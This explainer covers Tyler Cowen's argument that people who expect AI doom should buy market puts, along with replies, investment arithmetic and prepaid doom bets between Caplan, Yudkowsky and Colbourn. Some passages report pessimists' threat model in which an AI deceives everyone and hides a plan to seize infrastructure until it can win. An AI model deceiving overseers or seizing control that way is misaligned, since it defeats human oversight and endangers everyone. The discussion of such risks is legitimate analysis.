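# Tyler Cowen's challenge that people who expect AI doom should bet or trade on it

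## What Cowen asks, and what he infers when people decline

The American economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to kill everyone, or cause a comparable catastrophe, should hold investments that gain when things go badly. Most of them do not, and Cowen counts that against their view. The usual reply is that nobody could collect the winnings after everyone had died. Cowen thinks this reply fails because markets would fall well before then. Since 2023 the two sides have argued over whether such a trade would make money and what it shows when people refuse to make it.

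Cowen is a professor at George Mason University and, according to Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, a co-founder of the economics blog Marginal Revolution, where he has made most of this argument. He has never been convinced that AI will destroy the world, but he expects it to change the world a great deal. According to a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, he signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. That summer he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow its advance. An AI optimist, here, is anyone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, whatever they expect of AI's economic effects. Cowen is an optimist in this sense, and he wrote in 2023 that he expected the good from such radical technological change to outweigh the bad considerably.

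Cowen addresses AI pessimists, people who see a substantial probability that AI will kill everyone or do comparable damage. Many are rationalists, effective altruists or AI safety advocates, groups that overlap. Rationalists belong to a community that grew up around the website LessWrong and tries to reason in explicit probabilities. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide where money and work do the most good, and many of them rank AI among the gravest dangers. AI safety advocates are the researchers and campaigners who try to make AI less dangerous. The best-known pessimist, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long been a central figure among the rationalists.

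### The financial terms

A short position gains when the price of an asset falls. The classic way to take one is to borrow a share, sell it, and buy it back later, ideally at a lower price. If the share price rises instead, there is no limit to the possible loss.

A put option removes that danger. Its buyer pays a fixed price, the premium, for a contract that pays if a price falls below a set level before a set date. Suppose a stock index is at 100 and a put with a level of 70 costs 1. If the index drops to 50 in time, the put is worth 20. If the index never goes below 70, the buyer loses only the premium. Traders call such a put "out of the money" because its level is below today's price. Puts are ordinary tools, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff* describes investors turning to them in 2026 as AI stocks fell.

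A trader who is long volatility holds contracts that gain value when prices swing widely or when traders come to expect wide swings. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation, so a loan at 5% in a year of 3% inflation earns the lender about 2%. The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that market prices already reflect available information, so nobody can trade on known facts for easy profit.

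### How the challenge developed

Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023) compared beliefs about AI with market prices before Cowen did. Their *AGI and the EMH*, published on 10 January 2023, argued that low real interest rates meant either that transformative AI (AI that would speed up growth many times over or threaten extinction) was decades away or that markets were badly wrong. Anyone who thought markets were wrong could try to profit by betting that real rates would rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) later took up the academic version of the argument.

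In his own writing from the first half of 2023, Cowen asked for other things. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published on Marginal Revolution on 27 March, he compared AI with fire and the printing press, whose long-run effects nobody foresaw. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also declined to argue with pessimists on their terms, writing that destruction is easier to describe than a coherent future, so people become gloomier the longer they argue about an open future. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that when nobody knows when something will happen, the answer sometimes turns out to be "soon".

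That spring Cowen wanted the pessimists to produce scholarship. In May he announced an appearance on the EconTalk podcast, writing that the worriers "need to make a more convincing case" (Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*). On the programme he asked them for a mathematical model of the risk. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* records that someone opened a prediction market on whether he would concede by 15 October that such a model existed. In a column that the Star Tribune carried, he complained that he heard no systematic cost-benefit analysis.

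By 20 November 2023, just after OpenAI ousted its co-founder Sam Altman, Cowen had made his request for trades in a Bloomberg column about the safety debate, which Advisor Perspectives (2023) republished. He observed that market prices do not reflect the risk of doom, and argued that anyone who thinks AI will end the world could probably profit in "some intermediate period" by "going long on volatility and short on the market". He had asked AI pessimists whether they had adjusted their portfolios, and almost all had said no. Cowen's own views gave him no reason to adjust his, since a month earlier, in *Stop Worrying That AI Will Cause a Market Crash*, Cowen (2023) had judged that AI probably makes a crash less likely.

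In October 2024, Cowen turned the column's aside into a challenge in two Marginal Revolution posts. *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* came out of an informal debate at a Berkeley conference, where pessimists told him that the end would come as a complete surprise because a powerful AI would deceive everyone. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory*, he praised effective altruists for mastering subjects from mosquito nets to asteroids, but said he had never met one who understood finance at a comparable level.

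The argument resumed in August 2026. The science writer Tom Chivers had explained that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also saw a smaller chance that it would kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Cowen quoted him in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* and advised spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts far out of the money, keeping the rest of the portfolio in holdings that gain when prices rise, and regarding the premiums as a mistaken insurance policy if the fear proves wrong. In a second post, Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies*, he answered further objections, some of them from Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with effective altruists.

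Cowen's request became milder over time. In the 2023 column, he wrote of shorting the market. By 2026 he said he was close to the view that an investor should never be net short an asset, and he asked people only to pay a small annual premium. This makes the challenge harder to dismiss, since few well-paid professionals can say they cannot afford the premium.

### Four claims

Cowen's case contains four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

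- **A short position is a hedge for a pessimist.** A hedge is a holding that offsets a loss suffered elsewhere, as fire insurance does for a homeowner. Someone who already expects disaster, Cowen says, reduces risk by holding puts and is not gambling.
- **Bad outcomes will show warning signs that pay before the end.** Cowen expects a visible decline, a fall in markets early enough for a trader to collect and spend the gain. He suggests sending the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering in the years that remain. The contrary case is sudden doom, in which the catastrophe arrives before markets have fallen and no position pays.
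- **Market prices are a test that the pessimists are failing.** Once people consider shorting, he argues, they begin to see current prices as a "testing referendum" on their predictions, and prices give those predictions almost no support.
- **Those who do not trade do not fully believe.**

Cowen defends the claim about warning signs by arguing that prices fall when enough investors come to expect trouble. If prices do not fall at all before the end, years of further evidence and debate will have failed to convince even the investors closest to changing their minds. A pessimist who predicts this is predicting that the case for doom will never become more persuasive than it is today. Cowen asks why anyone should hold the view now if nothing in the next twenty years will persuade others. In August 2026 he called the surprise scenario "obviously absurd", though he granted that it does not strictly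 contradict itself.

The October 2024 post on finance theory also lists ten replies that Cowen calls "first-order wrong", meaning quick answers that dismiss the question without much thought. In several, the speaker is reluctant to trade because they do not want to gamble, do not know how to short, or own no shares anyway. Several others point to the upside, either the money already made on the chip maker Nvidia or how good the future will be if the world survives. Two concern timing, since the end may come without warning or at a date nobody can predict. In the other two, the speaker asks what use money is to people who are about to die, and whether the stock market predicted Hitler. Cowen answers the objection about gambling and leaves the others as an exercise, with a hint that AI models can help. He allows that more sophisticated defences of the same positions may exist.

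### Does declining to trade show disbelief?

In the 2023 column, Cowen attributed the pessimists' inaction to good sense, writing that they were "too sensible" to reason afresh from probabilities about every decision in life. By August 2026 he read the same behaviour more harshly. He argued that buying puts is easy, and that perhaps people do not buy them because their intuition "deep down" is that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

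Cowen's evidence comes from conversation and from reading Twitter. He reports that few if any of the worriers hold puts, though he credits the writer Aella with being in essence short the market. He gives more weight to the fact that nobody has told him they will study finance and look for a feasible way to short, or that AI will soon be good enough to explain how. He finds the second omission especially odd from people who expect AI to be powerful enough to destroy them. Because they are quick learners, he takes their lack of curiosity as a sign that something other than argument is involved.

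Cowen offers no survey or count, though he is probably right that few pessimists own puts. His claim that they lack curiosity is weaker. Halperin and colleagues had published their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, 21 months before Cowen wrote that he knew of no effective altruist who understood finance. The movement has also long encouraged some members to take highly paid jobs, including in trading, and give away much of their salary. After Cowen's October 2024 post, one effective altruist worked through possible hedges with the help of an AI model, which is very nearly what Cowen had said nobody does.

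Yudkowsky says that numerous people in the rationalist corner of Twitter "called it" well before 20 February, apparently referring to the Covid pandemic in 2020, and that some of them bought puts and made large profits. Ignorance of options therefore cannot fully explain why rationalists are not buying puts now. Cowen could take the episode as evidence that these people trade on a crash when they sincerely expect one. A pessimist could answer equally well that in early 2020 the crash looked weeks away, and buyers could expect to live to spend their winnings.

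In his second August 2026 post, Cowen said he is not generally a fan of psychoanalysing opponents, then guessed at the pessimists' motive. He imagined one protesting that 100 billion dollars in added costs from cyberattacks is too mundane a worry, that nobody may take the bigger and more dramatic fear away, and that this fear is "the social glue that bonds my in-group together". He inferred this motive from the number of errors he saw smart people making about finance, so if their replies are not errors, the inference has no basis. The guess is also hard to reconcile with what he had written earlier that month about pessimists secretly thinking things will turn out fine. Someone who secretly thinks that is not clinging to a fear, although they could perhaps profess one to belong to the group without quite feeling it.

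Some people on X have responded to Cowen by comparing AI doom to nuclear war, which many people have feared while, they assume, keeping ordinary portfolios. Those people don't seem to have been either wrong to worry or hypocritical, since someone can dread a war and campaign against it without touching their pension fund. Cowen can answer that missiles arrive within the hour, while AI trouble would build up in public. That is a fair distinction, but it means that what we can infer from a refusal to bet depends on whether there would be warning. In his November 2023 column, Cowen also rated AI no more dangerous than nuclear war, supervolcanoes or asteroids, and he did not ask people who fear those to buy puts.

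Cowen's inference has a logical weakness, because declining a trade shows disbelief only if the trade would pay a believer. An example with invented figures illustrates this. If half of the people who say they fear AI are sincere, and 80% of the sincere but only 2% of the insincere would buy puts, then learning that someone holds no puts should lower the chance that they are sincere from 50% to about 17%. If only 5% of the sincere would find puts worth buying, the chance falls only to about 49%. Cowen's conclusion holds only if the real figures are something like the first set.

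Some sincere pessimists have reasons to put their money elsewhere. The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who responded to the challenge in September 2026 (Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*), reported that the investment advice he hears from AI safety advocates is mostly bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommend large purchases of out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay if prices rise above a set level. They expect AI to transform the economy and see a chance that it kills everyone, and Yglesias argued that the transformation matters most to an investor. But he found it "a little embarrassing" for them that their view is not easier to distinguish from optimism.

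Cowen had already dismissed such holdings. He wrote that long positions are easy bets because they earn a normal return for their risk even when the theory behind them is wrong, and that only a person's shorts "reveal your true soul". This objection is fair for an index fund and roughly fair for Nvidia shares, but wrong for out-of-the-money calls, which expire worthless if the boom does not come. People who buy those calls are risking money on their beliefs, as Cowen recommends, but they are betting that AI will be enormously powerful, which Cowen also believes.

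Cowen also argues that the puts cost a true pessimist almost nothing. If the world ends suddenly, a buyer who paid the premiums out of savings will have consumed no less before dying. This is a reply to people who call the puts too expensive, but it isn't a reason to buy them, because the puts pay nothing in that scenario either. A sincere pessimist would want them only if some of the bad futures leave time to collect.

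## Would buying market insurance pay a pessimist?

In August 2026, Cowen proposed spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts and keeping the rest in shares. Whether this plan would pay depends on which of three futures occurs.

An investor might have $500,000 in a fund that tracks a stock index, now at 100. A one-year put with a strike price of 70 costs 0.80. If the index crashes to 50, the put is worth 20, or 25 times its premium. These figures, like those in the table, are only illustrative.

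| Future | The $500,000 in shares | The $10,000 in puts |
|---|---|---|
| AI boom without a crash | Rises, say to $650,000 | Expire worthless; the seller keeps the premium |
| Visible decline | Falls to $250,000 | The seller pays $250,000 |
| Sudden doom | Nobody is left to own it | Nobody is left to collect |

The puts pay only in a visible decline, the middle row of the table. They are useless in both of the futures that Tom Chivers had described, a boom and sudden extinction, and Cowen did not dispute this. He answered on Marginal Revolution that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, pass through "intermediate points of great worry and catastrophe" at which a holder can cash in. So the two men disagree about how likely a visible decline is.

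### How likely a crash has to be

A put that pays 25 times its premium breaks even if the chance of a crash is 4% a year. Suppose ordinary crashes, the kind that follow banking panics and recessions, have a 2% chance a year. The other 2 points are the seller's mark-up for taking on a rare but enormous loss. An investor with no view about AI gets back $5,000 on average for every $10,000 spent. A pessimist comes out ahead only if AI adds more than 2 percentage points a year to the chance of a visible market decline.

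Whether puts pay a pessimist depends on the chance that markets crash before doom, not just on the chance of doom. Two pessimists might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% a year, or about one in four over a decade. One thinks markets would usually crash first, and assigns 2.5 of the 3 percentage points to catastrophes that follow a visible decline. That makes the total chance of a crash 4.5%, and $10,000 of puts returns $11,250 on average. The other expects to be taken by surprise and assigns only half a point to a visible decline, so the same puts return $6,250. Becoming far more worried about sudden doom would not raise the second pessimist's expected return.

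Averages understate the value of insurance. People sensibly pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because money matters more to someone whose house has burned down. If a dollar in a crash is worth one and a half ordinary dollars to the buyer, the break-even chance of a crash falls from 4% to about 2.7%, and AI has to add only 0.7 points to the chance of a crash. If it is worth two, the puts are a good purchase even for someone who doesn't fear AI. But a pessimist who thinks the crash would come a few months before the end may value the money less than usual, unless they plan to give it away quickly.

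Some of Cowen's critics had said that markets are bad at pricing remote, unusual risks. He replied that this is all the more reason to buy the puts, and he is right that a seller who ignores AI will charge too little for protection against a decline that AI causes. Puts were also fairly cheap that month. The VIX, which measures the volatility that option prices imply for American shares over the next 30 days, stood at 14.39 on 28 August (Kass 2026, *Daily Diary*), compared with a long-run average of a little under 20. The VIX is only a rough guide to the price of Cowen's puts, because sellers charge relatively more for protection against extreme falls.

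An index put also pays out on crashes that have nothing to do with doom, including one that happens because AI disappoints. The economist Kotlikoff (2026), in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*, warned on 1 November that AI was about to bring down the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had by then fallen 8% from its peak of 6 October, far too little for a put at 70 to pay out. Someone who thinks AI is a bubble would buy the same puts that Cowen recommends to people who think AI could kill them. Yglesias argues that for an investor the opposite of the safety advocates' view is "it's all a bubble". If so, safety advocates should think a crash of that kind is less likely than other people do. If a pessimist puts the chance of an ordinary crash at 1.5% instead of 2%, the danger from AI has to add 2.5 percentage points before the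 puts are worth buying. This correction is probably small, because shares can collapse even when the technology works. Cowen pointed out in The Free Press that the big internet companies kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst.

### Why traders might never be paid

Yudkowsky argued in January 2023 that nobody can make money from foreseeing the end of the world. He was responding to the essay on interest rates by Halperin and colleagues, but most of his argument applies to any market.

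1. Traders move a price early because they expect to be paid later. Someone who foresees a bad harvest buys wheat now, and collects when the harvest has failed and everybody agrees that it has.
2. After an extinction nobody is left to agree on what happened, so that payment never comes.
3. A trader who foresees extinction can therefore profit only if other people come to expect it too, early enough for prices to move and for the trader to spend the gain.
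4. Yudkowsky thinks they will not. A professional who hears the case for doom, even after alarming news, will reason that if it is right they will be dead and unpaid, and if it is wrong they will be embarrassed and out of a job. So they leave their positions as they are.
5. Today's far-sighted traders can predict all this, and they don't trade on doom either.

On this view, calm prices show only that traders do not expect a widespread belief that everyone is about to die within the next few years. Prices would look the same whether AI was safe or was going to kill everyone without warning. Yudkowsky argued that even a person who knew for certain that everyone would die in 2030 would have no direct way to profit from it in the market over the next two years. He thought an asteroid would be different because people could at least agree that it was coming.

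This is a good argument against reading share prices as a forecast of extinction, but a much weaker one against buying puts. A put can pay if investors are frightened, even if none of them believes humanity is about to die, and a run of cyberattacks or a war over AI chips could frighten people who have never heard of Yudkowsky. He conceded something similar himself, that a trader can sometimes beat the market when other investors are oblivious by predicting a simple reaction, such as a jump in expected volatility. He reserved his scorn for long chains of inference about bonds. Others replied to him that growth and danger would probably speed up together, with AI-enabled terrorism or wars coming before any takeover.

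Cowen answers on Marginal Revolution that pessimists who don't expect share prices to fall before the catastrophe are predicting that nobody else will ever be persuaded. This assumes that people who are persuaded will sell their shares. The professional in Yudkowsky's story may well be half persuaded and still sees no profit in selling. An investor who expects an enormous boom before the catastrophe has even more reason to hold on. The belief could therefore spread quite far while share prices kept rising.

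Cowen has a stronger argument when he talks about events. If AI systems cause more and more damage on the way to a catastrophe, the damage will cost companies money whatever their shareholders think about extinction. Pessimists who reject this argument have to say that there would be little visible damage before the catastrophe. One of them did so on Twitter in August 2026, writing that by the time any humans start to worry about a takeover, AIs will "already control all infrastructure".

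Cowen replied on Marginal Revolution, first pointing out that the writer was already a human worrying about a takeover. He found it odd to claim such foresight while assuming that nobody else would notice the problems as they multiplied in public. He also asked how the pessimist could know about the end now if it was going to be so sudden and secretive.

Pessimists can coherently expect a catastrophe and also expect no warning of it, just as a seismologist can know that a fault will produce a great earthquake without expecting a warning on the day. They expect surprise because an AI planning to seize power would do better to hide the plan until it could win. Anyone can follow that reasoning in advance, but it does not help them spot the plan. The position is still a strong forecast, because it requires that weaker and clumsier systems do not cause serious trouble first. Someone who holds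 it with 95% confidence is right to ignore the puts, but they need an argument for that confidence, and the incentive to deceive is not enough by itself.

AI could also cause plenty of trouble without a market crash. The effective altruist who worked through Cowen's challenge with an AI model in November 2024 imagined AIs running most companies and trading with one another, so that share prices soared while life got worse for people. Cowen would be right about the warning signs, but the puts would still expire worthless.

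### An early warning that did pay

The best case for Cowen's advice comes from the pessimists' own circle. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, is a cryptographer whose design for digital money was a forerunner of Bitcoin. On 10 February 2020 he moved about 10% of his investments into S&P 500 puts that expired in April. Shares kept rising for another week or so, and the puts lost about 40% of their value. Then the market fell sharply over Covid. At their peak, by his recollection, the puts were worth 30 to 50 times what he had paid. He sold some along the way, and the rest went to zero as the market recovered. He ended with about ten times his stake, which roughly doubled his whole portfolio.

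Dai relied on a simple guess that other people would soon notice what he had noticed and then pay more for protection. He traded despite the efficient market hypothesis, and anyone who says that an outsider cannot profit from seeing a disaster early has to explain this trade.

Dai's Covid trade is an imperfect analogy for the AI case. He was betting on the next two months, so he paid one premium. Someone equally sure of a pandemic, but with no idea of the year, could not have copied him. A person who puts 10% of their remaining money into two-month puts, and does it again each time they expire worthless, has lost more than half of it after seven rounds, or about fourteen months. Covid also left almost all investors alive. Even then, Dai had to sell at the right time, because the market recovered so quickly that a buyer who held every put to the end would have made nothing.

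### Not knowing when

Cowen's plan is better suited to an uncertain date because the stake is small and the buyer renews it each year. In an August 2026 reply to Rob Wiblin, he argued that anyone who expects calamities in the next ten years, and thinks the evidence for them is growing, should own some puts even if they can't name the year. He said they don't need ten-year contracts.

This is correct but incomplete. In the example above, ten years of premiums come to $100,000, and a crash in any of those years pays $250,000. The buyer breaks even if AI adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a crash, which amounts to about an 18% chance of an AI-driven crash over the decade. Many pessimists would put the chance of a catastrophe higher than that, though not all of them would say the same of a crash they could profit from.

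Renewing the puts mainly insures against a fast crash, because each new put has a level 30% below the index at the time. If the index fell 15% a year for four years, investors would lose nearly half their money, but the index would not fall to the level of any put. The holder might still sell some puts at a profit if fear pushed up their price. A world that gradually loses control of AI might not produce a fast crash.

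Funds that hold volatility are a worse choice for someone who has to wait. They own futures, contracts whose value depends on the level of the VIX on a later date. In calm times those contracts are priced above the VIX and fall towards it as the date approaches, so the fund keeps selling low and buying high. The effective altruist who consulted an AI model found that one such fund, VIXM, had lost 90% of its value in about five years, or roughly 37% a year. Even the Covid panic only raised it to its price of about three and a half years earlier. Cowen had suggested going long volatility in 2023 and again in 2024, and these figures are evidence against that advice for anyone who would have to hold such a fund for years. They don't apply to the small annual spending on puts that he recommended in 2026.

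According to Cowen, Wiblin also said it is hard to know which stocks to short. Cowen answered that in that case the risk is "not that systemic", since a general disaster would drag down the whole index and nobody would need to pick stocks. But a pessimist can expect a period when some companies collapse and others make fortunes, followed by general disaster. The index might well rise during that period, in which case a put on it would pay nothing.

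### Holding AI stocks instead

Many pessimists think they should own more shares because of AI. Yglesias grants that the difference between a 5% and an 85% chance of extinction matters mathematically. But he thinks that, for anyone who isn't a financial professional, safety advocates and the biggest AI enthusiasts are making the same prediction about how powerful AI will be. He made good money by buying Nvidia on the advocates' advice, and says he would also have done well to follow another of their tips and take a job, with stock, at the AI company Anthropic.

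A formal version of the case appeared in November 2024 on the blog Model Thinking as *The end times portfolio is long*, which *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) excerpts at length. The essay models an investor who can hold a safe bond, an AI stock and a non-AI stock. It finds that the best mix does not depend on how heavily the investor discounts the future, so a high estimate of doom is no reason to hold fewer shares. With a single stock, the standard form of this result is

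share of wealth in stocks = (expected return − safe return) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of returns).

If stocks beat bonds by 5 percentage points a year with a standard deviation of 18%, and the investor's risk aversion is 3, a fairly ordinary value, the investor should hold about 51% in stocks. The formula for this share does not include the chance of dying suddenly. That chance affects how much the investor should spend now, but not how to divide the rest between stocks and bonds.

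This result depends on the model's assumption that the average return and the spread of returns stay the same every year until the end. That assumption excludes a visible decline beforehand, so the model cannot refute Cowen, whose argument is almost entirely about such a decline. It does show how extreme a view someone would need before shorting shares. A 50% crash with a yearly chance of 3% takes only 1.5 points off the expected return. The chance would have to exceed 10% a year to wipe out shares' 5-point advantage over bonds, and any gains from an AI boom would raise that threshold.

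Calls are the more aggressive way to bet on a boom. *My simple AGI investment and insurance strategy*, a 2024 LessWrong post, reports that its author bought calls on broad index funds and on funds of chip makers. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human mental work.) The post argues that option sellers charge too little for the chance of an AI boom because they rely on the market's history, in which very large one-year gains are rare. Its author expected large returns before any catastrophe and thought that some of the money could go to AI safety research. The calls had doubled in price since January, though the author admitted that this was partly due to luck unrelated to AI.

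In early 2026, SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, traded at $683, and a call on it with a level of $1,000 and about two and a half years to run cost $4.47. If the fund doubled in that time, the call would return about 80 times its price, so a buyer who thinks the chance of doubling is much above 1% should expect to gain. Such calls can also insure people who might lose their jobs to AI while share prices soar. A pessimist like Chivers, who thinks a boom likely and a visible decline unlikely, would do better to spend the $10,000 on these calls than on puts.

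An AI boom might still not raise the index. Readers of the LessWrong post objected that the profits could go to private companies, or that cheap AI could wipe out the margins of established ones. People who are right about AI can also lose heavily in the meantime. Cowen writes in The Free Press that the AI-focused hedge fund Situational Awareness lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026. The trading newsletter Moontower reports that the fund lost two-thirds of its assets and had to sell its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel. Its stock picks were so good that it was still up 80% for the year.

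Cowen's objection that long positions are "easy bets" concerns what a holding reveals about its owner. It is no reason to think that puts would make a pessimist more money. Cowen's own plan also keeps the rest of the portfolio long.

Some pessimists will not own AI companies for moral reasons. Wei Dai, who wants AI development to pause or stop, once turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he thought it would be wrong. He estimates that the stake would have grown 350-fold.

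## Bets paid in advance

In a prepaid bet, the optimist gives the pessimist money immediately, and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if the world has not ended. The pessimist therefore doesn't have to wait for a crash to get paid, as a buyer of put options does. The economist Garett Jones described this kind of contract on Econlib (2012) as an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist collects the premium up front and pays out only if things turn out fine.

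The best-known example dates from January 2017. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, where Cowen also teaches, thought Yudkowsky's fear of AI was fanciful and bet against it. He sent Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal, as he explained in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI (roughly, AI that pursues goals people did not intend and would not want) has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

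Most of the terms concern what counts as the end of the world. Caplan wins if biological humans are still walking the Earth's surface, whatever else has happened. Yudkowsky wins only if no such humans remain and an AI outside human control is using most of the resources humanity might have had in the universe on things of little value. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI that obeys them. If everyone still appears to be here, neither man may argue that they are living in a simulation. Caplan's heirs can claim the money, and Yudkowsky's main heir must pay it if their inheritance exceeds $200.

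This test is hard for a pessimist to meet. If an AI killed nine people in ten, Yudkowsky would still owe the money. Many pessimists fear catastrophes like that as well as extinction, but the optimist would win the bet in all those cases.

### A loan that doom forgives

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Financially, the bet is the same as a loan of $100 for 13 years that doubles in that time, which is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* makes the same comparison for a bet of $100 now against $200 in ten years, which is a loan at about 7.2% with all the interest due at the end.

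Whether such a loan suits the pessimist depends on what the money is otherwise worth to them. Call that real rate *r*. Leaving doom aside, the pessimist values $100 today as much as 100 × (1 + *r*)^13 dollars in 2030. If *p* is the probability of doom before then, they expect to repay $200 with probability 1 − *p*. The bet breaks even when

100 × (1 + *r*)^13 = 200 × (1 − *p*), or *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2.

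If *r* is zero, the pessimist needs to think doom is at least 50% likely by 2030 to take the bet. At 2% the figure is about 35%, and at 5.5% it is close to zero. So Yudkowsky's taking the bet doesn't, by itself, show whether he thought doom was more likely than not or barely possible. A person who owes money on a credit card at 20% should take Caplan's offer even if they have never thought about AI.

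The bet is even weaker evidence of Caplan's beliefs. If he would otherwise have invested the $100 until 2030, doom would wipe out the investment as well as the repayment, so the probability of doom hardly affects his choice. What matters is whether he could earn more than 5.5% elsewhere. Caplan himself wrote that he regarded the bet primarily as one on real interest rates staying below 5.5%, and that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

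The economist Robin Hanson had made this objection to Yudkowsky a decade earlier. In 2007 Yudkowsky had proposed a market in which people who expected a later apocalypse would pay gold each year to people who expected an earlier one. Once the earlier date had passed, the payments would reverse, with interest. Hanson replied that the prices would just reproduce interest rates, which reflect both people's impatience and their doubts about repayment. Yudkowsky later added a note conceding the point.

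Yudkowsky's reasons for betting in 2017 were partly a joke. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one on the Go program AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol and one on Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky thought he might use Caplan's luck by having him bet that the world would survive. He warned Caplan's readers that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about when the world would end.

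### Greg Colbourn's bets

Larger bets came later, and nearly all of the public ones involve Greg Colbourn, a British effective altruist. In 2024 he expected AGI within five years and put the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrived.

The first of these bets was between Greg Colbourn and Vasco Grilo, who had given most of his past donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety but had come to prefer animal welfare. Grilo guessed the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million. He paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, as he reported in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for American inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he picks in January 2028. Grilo was leaning towards The Humane League, an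 animal charity.

The money doubles in about three years and eight months, a real return of roughly 21% a year. This makes the bet a better test of belief than Yudkowsky's bet. If Colbourn's money was worth 5% a year to him, the break-even chance of doom is about 40%, and at 10% a year it is still 29%. The 10% rate is more than he was then paying, after inflation, to borrow against his cryptocurrency.

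But Colbourn also said that he expected his investments, mainly in cryptocurrency and start-ups, to more than double over the same period if the world survived. Someone who expects those returns should borrow at 21% even if they have no fear of AI. He also thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028, and he wanted to show that he was serious. His urgency about funding PauseAI comes from his beliefs about AI, but someone who puts the chance of doom at 5% might feel it as well.

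Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the bet, argued that Colbourn could have borrowed the €10,000 and repaid only about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that an ordinary loan would not have attracted attention. Another reader thought that losing bets made for publicity make betting a worse guide to what people believe. If a pessimist will accept bad odds to get noticed, others can't infer the pessimist's beliefs from those odds. Both complaints seem right, though Colbourn was open about his motives.

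In March 2025 a donor who posts as bruce made a similar deal, paying $5,000 to PauseAI's American branch. In return, Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion biological humans were alive on each date. The repayments total only one and a half times the original sum, but the first was due so early that the yearly rate is again about 21%. The billion-person threshold is also more favorable to the pessimist than Caplan's, since Colbourn would owe nothing on either date if a catastrophe had left a billion survivors or fewer.

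Colbourn had wanted to bet against someone who dismissed the danger, but most of his offers came from fellow effective altruists. Caplan (2026), who did dismiss it, announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he had paid Colbourn $250 and would receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world had not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan was pleased that he would double his money in under four years this time.

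Caplan also wrote that, despite Yudkowsky's many disciples, nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until then. But Colbourn had reported in 2024 that he had tried to interest Caplan, without success. More importantly, most pessimists should refuse these terms. At a real rate of 2%, the 2026 bet breaks even only for someone who puts the chance of extinction before 2030 at about 46%. Someone who expects a 30% chance of doom over the next twenty years is a pessimist, but would lose money on average by taking the bet.

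Optimists have also been reluctant to bet. By spring 2024, Colbourn had spent nearly a year offering on X to accept up to $250,000 and repay double after five years. He had found one taker, for about $30. The offer was a return of about 15% a year for anyone who thinks doom unlikely. Others may not have seen it, or may have doubted that a stranger would repay them, but presumably they did not secretly fear AI.

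### Who will repay?

That doubt is the main practical problem with prepaid bets. Jones thought the pessimist's obstacle was "your own trustworthiness". He suggested that a pessimist who received $1 might promise to repay $2 after twelve years with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it. In his example, the risk of default raises the implied interest rate from about 6% to about 12% a year.

The risk of default is greatest with the most sincere pessimists. Someone certain that the world will end in 2029 has no reason to keep any money for 2030, and may have spent everything by then. A commenter on Caplan's first bet said that Yudkowsky's ability to repay depends partly on how devoted he remains to the cause. Grilo considered how much default he could tolerate. He thought global shares would return about 5% a year, so he needed to receive only 60% of the promised sum to match that return, and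 he expected to receive 90%. Colbourn said that he valued his reputation more than the stakes and would pay even if he thought doom 90% likely.

A pessimist who does plan to repay can lose by betting whether or not the world ends. Suppose they receive $10,000, owe $20,000, and lock away the full $20,000 to be safe. They now have $10,000 less to spend before the end than if they had refused the bet. Interest on the locked money does not make up for this. At a real return of 2%, Yudkowsky would have had to set aside about $155 in 2017 to be sure of repaying Caplan in 2030, and Caplan had given him only $100.

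Yudkowsky raised this objection with Colbourn. Colbourn answered that he thought the world had about an even chance of lasting more than five years, and that he planned to keep about half his money for that case anyway. This is a reasonable reply, because savings that a person would hold anyway can back the debt, which leaves the optimist's money as extra spending. The reply works less well for someone who is nearly certain of doom and would otherwise have no savings.

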